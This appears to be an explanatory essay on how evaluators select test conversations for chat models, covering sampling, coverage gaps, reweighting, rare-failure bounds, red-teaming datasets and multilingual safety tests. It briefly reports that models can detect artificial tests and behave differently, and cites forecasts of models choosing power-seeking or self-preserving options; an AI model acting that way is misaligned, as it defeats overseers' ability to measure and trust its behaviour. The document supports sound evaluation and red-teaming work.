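# How evaluators choose test conversations for chat models, and how crowdsourcing widens coverage

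## What a test conversation is and why the choice of them matters

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. People ask chat models to fix code, translate letters, explain lab results or argue about politics, in most written languages, and nobody can check the replies to everything that users might type. An evaluator therefore sends the model a selection of test conversations, each made of one or more user messages, and a judge, either a person or another language model, decides whether the replies are acceptable. The evaluator then uses a few thousand of these verdicts to draw a conclusion about millions of untested conversations, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the choice of test conversations.

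### What the model receives

A chat model usually starts from nothing with each new message, even though on screen it appears to remember the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the calling program resends the whole conversation with every new message unless the developer opts for a newer feature that stores it. Each request contains the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. It can also contain a system prompt, which is text from the developer, normally hidden from users, that sets the model's role and rules. Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation* explains that software then joins all of this into one long text, with special markers to show where each turn starts and ends.

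The earlier replies in a test conversation need not come from the model, because Anthropic lets developers write them. An evaluator can therefore place a model in the middle of a conversation it never had, say at the ninth message of a quarrel over a tax return, and look only at its next reply. The system prompt can also change how a model answers the same question. If the prompt makes the model a tutor for children, a test without it may not show how the tutor would answer its pupils.

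### One turn or several, fixed or live

The simplest test conversation is a single-turn prompt, which consists of one user message and one reply. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic engineers, single-turn tests were the main method for earlier language models, and multi-turn tests have become more common as models have improved. A multi-turn conversation can expose faults that a single question cannot, such as losing track of an allergy the user mentioned at the start, or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects for the third time. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), defines a conversation as multi-turn only if replies depend on earlier turns and can affect later ones, which excludes a batch of separate questions on one topic.

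When a test conversation has several turns, someone has to decide what the user says next. In a fixed test set, the evaluator decides this beforehand. MT-Bench, an early multi-turn test, uses the same second question whatever the model answered to the first. Models are easy to compare this way because they all receive the same user messages. In live interaction, the user can respond to what the model says, for example by answering a clarifying question or pressing harder if the model gives way under mild pressure. But two models then no longer go through the same conversation, so part of any difference between their scores may come from what the users said.

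A live test also needs a user, who can be a person or a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a test in which a simulator with an assigned persona talks to the model for five turns and adapts to its answers. A separate model then reads the transcript and assigns the final reply one of four verdicts.

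OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an intermediate form of test conversation. Evaluators take a real conversation, remove the old model's reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. The user's words are real and the context can be many turns long, but the test covers only one reply and doesn't show how the user would have reacted to it.

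### How replies become a score

If a question has one right answer, a short program can compare the reply with it. Most chat has no single right answer, so the judge works from written criteria. According to Anthropic's engineers, code is fast and cheap but tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form, model judges can grade open-ended replies but need regular comparison with human verdicts, and people are slow and expensive. Evaluators often run each test conversation several times because a model may answer the same message differently each time.

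The score is then usually an average, such as the share of replies that pass. In red-teaming, where testers try to make the model fail, the score is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge decides produced the unwanted behavior. Every conversation normally counts the same, so the score depends on the mix of conversations. For example, a hypothetical model might give acceptable replies to 95 percent of everyday questions in English and 60 percent of medical questions in Hindi. It would score 91.5 percent on a test with nine English questions for every Hindi one, and 77.5 percent on a test with equal numbers of each.

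### Representing use and finding failures

Which of those figures is right depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The target distribution is the mix of conversations that the conclusion should apply to, for instance everything that users of one product will ask in a year. The test distribution is the mix actually in the test. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the two caused by how the evaluator obtained the conversations. Accidental differences shrink as a test grows, but ten times as many prompts from the same three engineers will still be skewed in the same direction. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three minimum conditions for any safety claim. The test inputs must match real use, the sample must be large enough, and there must be some reason to think that passing reflects more than having learned the test.

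Some sampling bias is deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, gives results on conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. Hard cases show more clearly whether a new model has improved. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

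Coverage is how much of the target distribution, or of a stated list of situations and failure types, a test reaches. A failure type is a class of bad replies that counts as one finding, however many conversations show it. To see where coverage is thin, evaluators divide conversations into strata, which are groups they sample and report separately, such as medical questions in Hindi. A small random sample of real conversations can miss whole strata even though it has no sampling bias. Taking one conversation from every stratum gives wide coverage, but the resulting test may look nothing like real use.

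Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, formally separate the two problems for benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. They arrange a benchmark's questions from easy to hard. If the benchmark has too many easy questions for its purpose, two models that differ only on hard ones will look nearly equal. They call this a measure mismatch. If part of the difficulty range has no questions, there is a coverage gap, and a model can improve greatly in that part while its score hardly changes. Their analysis covers only difficulty, but the distinction also applies to languages, topics or kinds of user. An evaluator can correct a mismatch afterwards by weighting the results, but can't correct a coverage gap this way because there are no results to weight.

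One sample rarely serves both purposes. Suppose that once in every ten million conversations, a model tells a parent to give a child the adult dose of an uncommon medicine. An evaluator who wants to know how the model usually behaves draws a million conversations at random from real use. That sample gives good estimates of anything common, but it has only about a 10 percent chance of containing even one such dosing error. OpenAI uses the same proportions to explain what its replay method cannot find. A colleague then writes 500 conversations in which worried parents ask about uncommon medicines, and 40 of the replies contain the error. She has found a type of failure that the random sample would probably have missed, and the developer can work on it. Her 8 percent failure rate doesn't measure how often real parents receive the wrong dose, because she chose the situation for its danger.

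Rare failures matter when a product is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe replies in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it is answering billions of requests. Many evaluators therefore want evidence about both ordinary use and rare failures, and some want it from a single test set. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), who build evaluations with panels of experts, write in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that these two aims are in tension: the set should reproduce the messy phrasing and unclear intent of actual users, but it should also probe known weaknesses and include enough high-risk prompts to support a statistical finding.

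### Where test conversations come from

Evaluators get test conversations from five main sources. In-house writers, either staff or hired experts, cover situations they already know to be difficult or dangerous, but miss users, phrasings and faults outside their own experience. Records of real use include ordinary requests in users' own words and in roughly their true proportions, but miss very rare failures, people who do not use the product, and whatever users will start to try when a more capable model arrives. Crowdworkers, who are recruited through an online platform and paid for short tasks, can hold ordinary conversations in languages or on topics with few records, but they seldom have the real need that leads someone to use a chatbot. An adversarial crowd, instructed to make the model fail, finds faults that the staff did not think of, but misses ordinary use and the harms that only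 a specialist could provoke or recognize. Language models can write thousands of variations for any gap the evaluator can describe, but they tend to return to familiar patterns, so they are weakest at gaps nobody has described.

Access often determines the choice before evaluators can weigh these merits. Only the developer has full records of real use. Outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat, whose makers offered free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues treat WildChat as a useful but weaker substitute for recent private data in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replay method. Recruiting actual users can also be impractical. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) regards prompts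 from a product's real users as the gold standard, but its example is Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, and many of Khanmigo's users are children. An auditor there might have to use the sentence outlines that Khan Academy recommends to students, or a set of student conversations that it has released. The outlines show how Khan Academy hopes students will write, which may differ from how they do write.

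The source of a conversation also affects how artificial it looks to the model. Williams and colleagues warn that models can sometimes detect from signs of artificiality that they are being tested and then behave differently, so a test may give misleading results even if it has the right topics in the right proportions. Conversations from real use have fewer of these signs than exam-style questions do.

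### From prompt lists to automated testers

Around 2021, the standard way to test a language model was a fixed list of separate questions, such as the exam questions of MMLU or the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Dialogue researchers were already using test conversations, because answers to separate questions reveal little about how a system performs in open conversation. For the Bot Adversarial Dialogues dataset, crowdworkers tried to get offensive replies from three early dialogue systems, producing about 5,000 conversations. Other researchers soon used those conversations as a starting point for generating attacks with a language model. At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) then collected a larger set of human-written attacks for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, with 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers.

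In 2023 one group of researchers introduced MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 two-turn conversations, and Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put their own questions to models and vote on the replies. The two still illustrate the alternatives open to evaluators, and *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first as a controlled setting and the second as a real-use one. MT-Bench also helped to establish the use of models as judges, because GPT-4's verdicts on the replies agreed with people's more than 80 percent of the time. Evaluators then began to automate the user's side of the conversation too. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes training one model to attack another and rewarding attacks that differed from earlier ones, since automated testers had often repeated known strategies or found new ones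 that did not work. By September 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra with both a fixed set of machine-written attacks and automated attackers that adapted to the model's answers. Its replay method, which it had described that June, instead drew on about 1.3 million conversations from ordinary users.

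## Deciding which conversations the test should represent

Before looking for conversations, an evaluator has to decide what the test should measure. Suppose a health insurer plans to put a chat model on its website. The managers want to know how often it will give members a wrong answer next year. The office that serves Vietnamese speakers wants to know whether the model works for them. A staff doctor worries about members who have chest pain and call it indigestion, and the security team worries about strangers trying to get at members' records. No single set of conversations would address all four concerns.

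### Four possible targets

The managers are asking about typical use. Their target distribution is every conversation that members will have with the assistant in a year, so the natural test is a random sample of similar conversations. The insurer can later compare the failure rate from this test with what happened. Evaluators still have to choose whether to sample messages or whole conversations. For OpenAI's replay method, Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random, so a chat with forty messages could enter the sample at forty points and a one-message chat at only one. This gave them a rate per message, which may be quite different from the share of users who ever meet a failure.

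To answer the question about Vietnamese speakers, the evaluator has to sample their messages separately. If they send 2 percent of all messages, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of theirs, too few to tell a failure rate of 5 percent from one of 15 percent.

The doctor is asking about rare, severe cases, so she doesn't need a random sample. She would list the emergencies that members might describe badly, collect several conversations for each, and report which ones the assistant missed. Her test represents only the emergencies on that list, so her result, like the 8 percent in the dosing example, doesn't give a rate for ordinary use.

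The security team is concerned with deliberate misuse, which has no stable mix of conversations to sample from because attackers drop methods that fail and repeat those that work. A failure rate under attack means little unless the evaluator also reports how many attempts the attackers made and how skilled they were.

OpenAI divides its testing similarly. It keeps targeted tests for rare but severe risks because, at the scale it used, it does not expect replay to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

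### Why the results should stay separate

If evaluators combine ordinary conversations and attacks into one score, the models' ranking can depend on the ratio they happened to choose. Suppose model A fails in 1 percent of ordinary conversations and 30 percent of attacks, while model B fails in 3 percent and 20 percent. On a test with equal numbers of each, A fails 15.5 percent of the time and B 11.5 percent, so B looks safer. With nine ordinary conversations for every attack, A fails 3.9 percent of the time and B 4.7 percent, so A looks safer. Reporting the four figures separately lets the insurer weigh the trade-off. A combined score also counts a missed heart attack and a wrong office address as one failure each.

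OpenAI has some evidence that results on hard cases are a poor substitute for results on typical use. Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether various kinds of bad behavior would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. For kinds whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the right direction 92 percent of the time, while scores on conversations that earlier models had handled badly did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For the one model whose rates the team predicted without seeing the outcome, replay did no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

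Separate reporting also helps when one test has become too easy. In its GPT-5 safety report, OpenAI reports results on its standard set of requests for disallowed content separately from results on a harder set meant to resemble real traffic. Recent models handle the standard set almost perfectly, so its scores no longer reveal small improvements, and averaging the two sets would make any change on the harder one look smaller.

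### Strata and the overall failure rate

Within a single target, an evaluator can combine results properly, provided that the shares are known. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all strata, of each stratum's share of real use times its failure rate:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here w is a stratum's share, r is its failure rate, and the shares add up to 1. The shares can come from a product's own records or from published data on what people ask chat models.

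Take an invented assistant with three strata, and an evaluator who tests it on advice and coding only:

| Stratum | Share of real use | Failure rate | Adds to real rate | Share of test | Adds to test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 80% | 1% | 0.8 points | 40% | 0.4 points |
| Coding | 15% | 4% | 0.6 points | 60% | 2.4 points |
| A poorly supported language | 5% | 20% | 1.0 points | 0% | 0 points |
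| Total | 100% | | 2.4% | 100% | 2.8% |

The test's result of 2.8 percent is close to the true 2.4 percent only by luck. The test has far too many coding conversations, which raises the rate, and none in the language where the assistant does worst, which lowers it. An evaluator who later saw the true rate might well conclude that the test was sound.

Now suppose she notices the excess of coding and reweights the results to match real use. Advice and coding together make up 95 percent of use, so she gives advice a weight of 80/95 and coding 15/95. This produces a rate of about 1.5 percent, which is further from the truth than before. Reweighting removed the mismatch but could not fill the coverage gap, because she never sampled the third stratum. If she knows that the language accounts for 5 percent of use, she can still report a range. The two tested strata contribute 1.4 percentage points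 and the third contributes between 0 and 5, so the overall rate lies between 1.4 and 6.4 percent. The range is wide, but it contains the true rate, and all of its width comes from the untested stratum, so she knows where to collect more conversations.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of model judges, gives two conditions under which weighting can recover the error rate for a different mix of cases. The test must cover every kind of case in the target mix, and each kind must have the same chance of failure in both places. An evaluator can break the second condition without noticing. If her coding conversations are textbook exercises and real users paste in thousands of lines of broken software, giving coding its correct weight of 15 percent will not fix the score. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) includes the coverage condition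 in its definition of a deployment-weighted score, which may give weight only to profiles that the test distribution also contains.

Weighting also makes the overall estimate less precise when a stratum contains few conversations. If the test had included ten conversations in the neglected language, each would represent half a percent of all use, and one more failure among them would raise the overall estimate by half a point. It is safer to oversample small strata from the start and weight them down afterwards. Even then, a small stratum has little effect on the overall rate. If the developer halved the failure rate in that language from 20 to 10 percent, the overall rate would fall only from 2.4 to 1.9 percent, so the developer should also report the language's failure rate separately.

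### How far the mix changes scores and rankings

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues at Microsoft pointed out that counting every prompt equally treats the prompts as a representative sample of some target, which benchmark makers seldom define. They recalculated the scores of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks of the time, giving the prompts different weights. Some weights were based on clusters of prompts that the models tended to get right or wrong together, and others were drawn at random 100,000 times for each benchmark.

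On three of the benchmarks, which tested logical inference and common sense, random weights changed a model's score by up to 10 percent. The cluster-based weights moved some models by up to five places. On the inference benchmark, ANLI, the top two models swapped places in about half of the random draws. On the fourth benchmark, CNN/Daily Mail, which tests news summarization, the models almost never changed order.

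The random draws are weaker evidence about targets than they look. Nobody's real use resembles a random set of weights, and statisticians use such draws to estimate ordinary sampling error. The top two models on ANLI may have swapped places mainly because they were nearly equal and its 1,200 test prompts were too few to separate them.

A later paper, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), compares mixes of questions that someone might actually choose. It pools 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks and labels each by subject, skill and cultural setting. Sets of 1,000 questions were then drawn in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and in the subject proportions of two existing benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena. For 15 open-weight models, the average gap between a model's best and worst score across the four mixes was 3.4 percentage points in English and about 5 in Korean. The ranking stayed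 broadly the same, but models with similar scores could swap places. With a mix designed for a legal chatbot, a smaller model overtook the one that led on the general mix. With a mix for a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two models kept their places, but a different model came third.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real prompts using about 136,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where roughly 30 percent of the prompts concern programming and AI. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three of them were in the top five for processing and analyzing data. For home maintenance, the ranking was almost the same as the overall one. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose and weight the categories, so a team making a tutor for teenagers could leave out programming and give school subjects more weight.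 However, reweighting doesn't correct for poor judging. When only one of two answers to a mathematics question was correct, voters picked it just 74 percent of the time.

All of this depends on how the evaluator draws the strata. Topic is the obvious basis, but a model that fails in one conversation won't necessarily fail in others on the same topic. Ailem and colleagues found that prompts with similar meanings tended to produce similar results only in news summarization. On ANLI, prompts with similar results shared a reason for failure, such as the need to add up numbers. An evaluator who sorted by topic could miss that weakness because the failures would be spread across sport, finance and history. Finer strata help only up to a point, because each one holds fewer conversations. Jung and colleagues tried between 100 and 600 topic clusters and settled on 400, because two models' results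 became impossible to tell apart more often as the number of clusters grew.

### How many conversations a claim needs

Suppose a test of n conversations finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 clean conversations, the bound is 1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. The test cannot rule out a lower rate, such as 0.5 percent. If one of the conversations fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

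The rule holds only for the distribution that the conversations came from, and only if they are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide closer to the evidence of ten independent conversations than of 300. The bound for each stratum depends on the number of conversations from that stratum. In a random sample of 300 from the assistant in the table, about 15 conversations would be in the poorly supported language. If none of those 15 contained a failure, the evaluator could rule out only failure rates above about 18 percent for those users. The bound covers types of failure that nobody has thought of, but estimating how many such types remain takes other methods.

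To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 conversations with no failures. A test of 300 conversations has a 99.7 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs at that rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. For a product with a million conversations a day, that comes to ten failures a day. According to the same paper, models with similar benchmark scores can differ in this number by an order of magnitude, and the number depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

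OpenAI analyzed 1.3 million conversations for its replay study, so a large developer can manage 300,000, but few outsiders can. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion conversations without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats all failure rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion as too low to estimate by plain sampling.

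Dividing conversations into strata partly solves this problem. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the excess. Suppose medical emergencies make up one in 1,000 conversations. If an evaluator tests 3,000 of them and finds no failures, the failure rate within that stratum is below one in 1,000, so failures in emergencies affect fewer than one in a million conversations overall. She would have needed three million random conversations to establish the same bound. But the bound doesn't cover failures in the other 999 of every 1,000 conversations.

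### Extrapolating from small tests to rare failures

The 3/n rule uses only whether each conversation failed. Jones and colleagues get more information from each message by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behavior in reply. Two messages that have each produced a hundred refusals could have probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion. An ordinary test would count both as clean, but the first is more concerning because it is a million times more likely to produce the behavior.

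Their forecast works as follows. They estimate the probability p for each of, say, 1,000 test messages and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. They keep the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of messages scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Then they extend the line to where the share falls to one in 100,000. This gives a forecast for the riskiest message among 100,000, although they tested only 1,000. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight.

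The researchers checked the forecasts on sets of up to 100,000 machine-written messages that tried to obtain dangerous information from Claude models. When they used 900 messages to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line.

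The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. Jones and colleagues wrote system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Their worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may not predict what it does in an open conversation.

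This method reaches further than the 3/n rule because it makes assumptions that the rule doesn't. The line has to stay straight beyond the data, and it is fitted to ten points, so a different test set can change its slope. Test messages and later messages must come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt or users find new uses for the product. Jones and colleagues didn't check any forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond its test set, so extending the line to billions of messages goes further than they tested. In most of the misuse experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful reply, or of a keyword in it, because sampling thousands of replies to every message would have taken too much computation, but a model can give the same information in many other words.

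Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address that last problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This works like the reweighting of strata and has the same limit, which is that the altered model must be able to produce every reply that the original could. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language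 Models*, repeatedly shifting effort toward partial replies that seem likely to end in a failure. They also need internal access, because they use the model's internal signals to identify those replies.

Both techniques estimate the risk of a message that someone has already chosen, and small changes to the message can greatly change that risk. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful replies. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The researchers could still use a sample of these rewordings to predict the worst case among new messages, but those messages were further rewordings of the same 309 requests.

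## Writing test conversations in-house and how they become narrow

Once an insurer like the one in the previous section has chosen its targets, its quickest source of test conversations is its own staff. They can start writing the same day, without user records, and go straight to the emergencies or privacy breaches that worry their colleagues. But people who share an office usually share a language, a legal system and a sense of what a normal question looks like, and their prompts tend to reflect this.

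### What writers start from

Some teams begin with a policy, such as the developer's rules on medical advice, and write some requests that each rule allows and some that it forbids. Others write a few prompts for each entry in a published list of harms, or rework past incidents such as customer complaints. Writers then invent prompts for whatever these sources don't cover. Most projects mix these methods. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety test in ten African languages, bases its ten categories of harm on an earlier benchmark, the usage policies of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the work of two specialists in AI governance in Africa.

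Each starting point for writing test conversations leaves some cases out. A policy covers what its writers foresaw. Incident records depend on who can report an incident and in which language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites research showing that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Every test that reuses a published list has the same gaps as the list.

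*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports this last problem in interviews with 22 people who had made or reused red-teaming datasets. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples for every category in a published taxonomy. That reasoning depends on the taxonomy being complete. Another interviewee, building a test about social stigma, collected stigmas from papers and from people he asked, then kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming. Only three came from industry, so the interviews are weaker evidence about large companies, where a writer may be able to consult a lawyer or a doctor.

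### What the writers' knowledge leaves out

The topics are the first thing to narrow. One question in a collection written by African professionals was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. A writer in California could write a hundred prompts about smoking without thinking of that belief.

Writers also assume laws and institutions without mentioning them. Someone in Ohio who asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit has American law in mind and will probably judge the reply by it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a researcher working abroad who could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

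The set narrows further because people write in the languages and dialects they know. Translating the prompts afterwards helps only partly. Gaikwad notes that translation tends to lose slang, local euphemisms, religious and political references, and the habit of mixing two languages in one message. A question written by a California office worker also still reflects that person's concerns after it is translated into Vietnamese.

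Staff also phrase prompts differently from real users. They know what a model needs in order to answer, so they include it. A typical in-house health prompt gives the patient's age, the symptom and how long it has lasted. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of about 11,000 real health conversations with chat models, found that users leave out important context, ask for the same information repeatedly and ask leading questions that invite the model to agree with them. If every test prompt is complete, the evaluator never learns whether the model would ask for a missing fact. In-house test conversations are often short, too. Of the 22 people in the interview study, 19 had worked on single-turn prompts, although several thought that longer conversations would expose more faults.

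### Imitating the examples

Instructions for writers normally include a few sample prompts, and writers copy them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the examples in the instructions for 14 language-understanding benchmarks with the questions that crowdworkers then wrote. They looked for the most common short word pattern in each set of examples, such as "how long did". On average, that pattern appeared in 73 percent of the examples and about 60 percent of the finished questions. In some datasets, the pattern was more common in the questions than in the examples. For Quoref, a test of whether models can work out whom or what a text refers to, about 36 percent of the examples asked for a name in similar words, compared with about 59 percent of the questions.

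The pattern might simply be the natural way to ask such questions. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples:

| Task | Pattern | Share with examples | Share without examples | Different patterns with examples | Different patterns without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
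| Whom a text refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

Ten students is a small group, but the effect is large and in the same direction in both tasks. "How long" remained common even without examples, so part of that pattern comes from the task.

Adding more examples doesn't necessarily help, because several of the datasets where writers exaggerated the pattern had relatively long lists of examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied prompts and showing each writer a different random selection from it. They also suggest counting word patterns during the writing, while the team can still change the instructions.

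### Recognizing the writer

Individual writers have habits that a model can learn. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three crowdsourced datasets in which a small share of the writers had produced most of the examples. One person had written 24 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to guess from a question alone which of the most productive writers had written it. On the everyday-knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA, its scores for the top five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

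A model trained on examples by the same people who wrote the test can score well without being equally good at the task. Geva and colleagues trained BERT on questions by some of the OpenBookQA writers and tested it on questions by others. For all five groups of new writers they tried, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets they studied were mixed.

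To check whether new writers had just written harder questions, the researchers moved between 10 and 30 percent of a productive writer's questions into the training data, removing other questions to keep its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. A small sample should not have helped so much if the questions were simply hard. The change was slight on the third dataset, MNLI, which has 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. The researchers recommend that the people who write a test should not also write the training data.

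Both studies used models far weaker than current ones and trained them on the datasets that supplied the test questions. Their figures for inflated scores therefore don't carry over to a chat model that has never seen its evaluator's prompts. Their findings about how people write are more likely to last, because writers still work from examples and have favorite phrasings. Practitioners report similar repetition in prompts for chat models, though these reports are impressions rather than measurements. One told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, covers more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences reword the same action. Another noticed that many prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, differed only superficially.

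### The same harmful requests in six languages

Gaikwad tested what an English-only set can miss by machine-translating 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered in all six languages, and an even smaller model judged whether each reply was safe. Gaikwad then set aside the 25 requests about copyright. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so a safe result on those requests might only mean that it was unable to comply.

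The remaining 75 requests drew no unsafe replies in English and 35 unsafe replies out of 375 in the other languages, or 9.3 percent. Each of those languages had between five and eight unsafe replies. Twenty-four of the 35 came from the 25 requests that supply background text for the model to work with.

The 375 prompts are 75 requests in five translations, so they aren't independent, but the difference holds without pooling them. Even in Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, chance alone would produce a five-to-zero gap in that direction only about 3 percent of the time.

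The unsafe replies are harder to interpret, because the translations may have changed some requests and no speaker of the languages checked the judge's verdicts. Yoruba's rate of 24 percent on requests with background text is based on six replies that no Yoruba speaker had read. A partial check of the translations, which kept only requests where two translation programs roughly agreed, changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points, but there was no similar check on the judge. Gaikwad calls the result an existence proof and the rates a lower bound, since prompts written by native speakers might expose more. Calling the rates a lower bound is too confident, because a judge that misreads Yoruba could also have called safe replies unsafe. The experiment tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so it gives no estimate for the much larger models behind popular products.

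Gaikwad's main argument goes beyond translation. A benchmark starts with a list of harms that its makers chose, and an automated attacker scored only on those harms cannot show that one is missing. Several studies have found that automated attackers discover more faults than people do on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost, but searching harder only gives a more accurate picture of the harms already listed.

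The argument relies on two cases in which a test was sound for what it covered but missed problems elsewhere. For years, cryptographers judged bank security by the mathematics of its codes. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty installations and human procedures, which the mathematical tests did not cover. Makers of pulse oximeters, which read blood oxygen through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

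The HarmBench experiment supports only part of this. Its requests came from the existing list, so it shows that a test can miss failures by leaving out languages, but it doesn't uncover any harm that the list omits. The conclusion is true almost by definition for an attacker confined to a list. It is less certain for a language model asked to suggest missing entries, because its training data includes a lot about places its developers have never visited. Gaikwad accepts that the conclusion could be wrong, and that outside evaluators would be less necessary if an automated attacker working from an English-centered list found local harms as often as local evaluators do.

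Developers can also add harms to the list after users encounter them. Gaikwad agrees that this has probably reduced failures in other languages, but it works best for people whose complaints reach the developer.

### Bringing in local experts

One response is to get questions from people who know the places the tests leave out. In a Google-led project, 155 professionals in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, wrote 8,091 questions meant to expose faults in AI systems. The question about young Nigerian smokers was one of them. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a safety benchmark from some of the questions the professionals had written in English.

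For each question, GPT-5 then wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave in that country and situation. Other models wrote two conversations of three to five turns, one in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages. The team discarded poor translations, which removed Tumbuka entirely and left only 39 test items in Nyanja.

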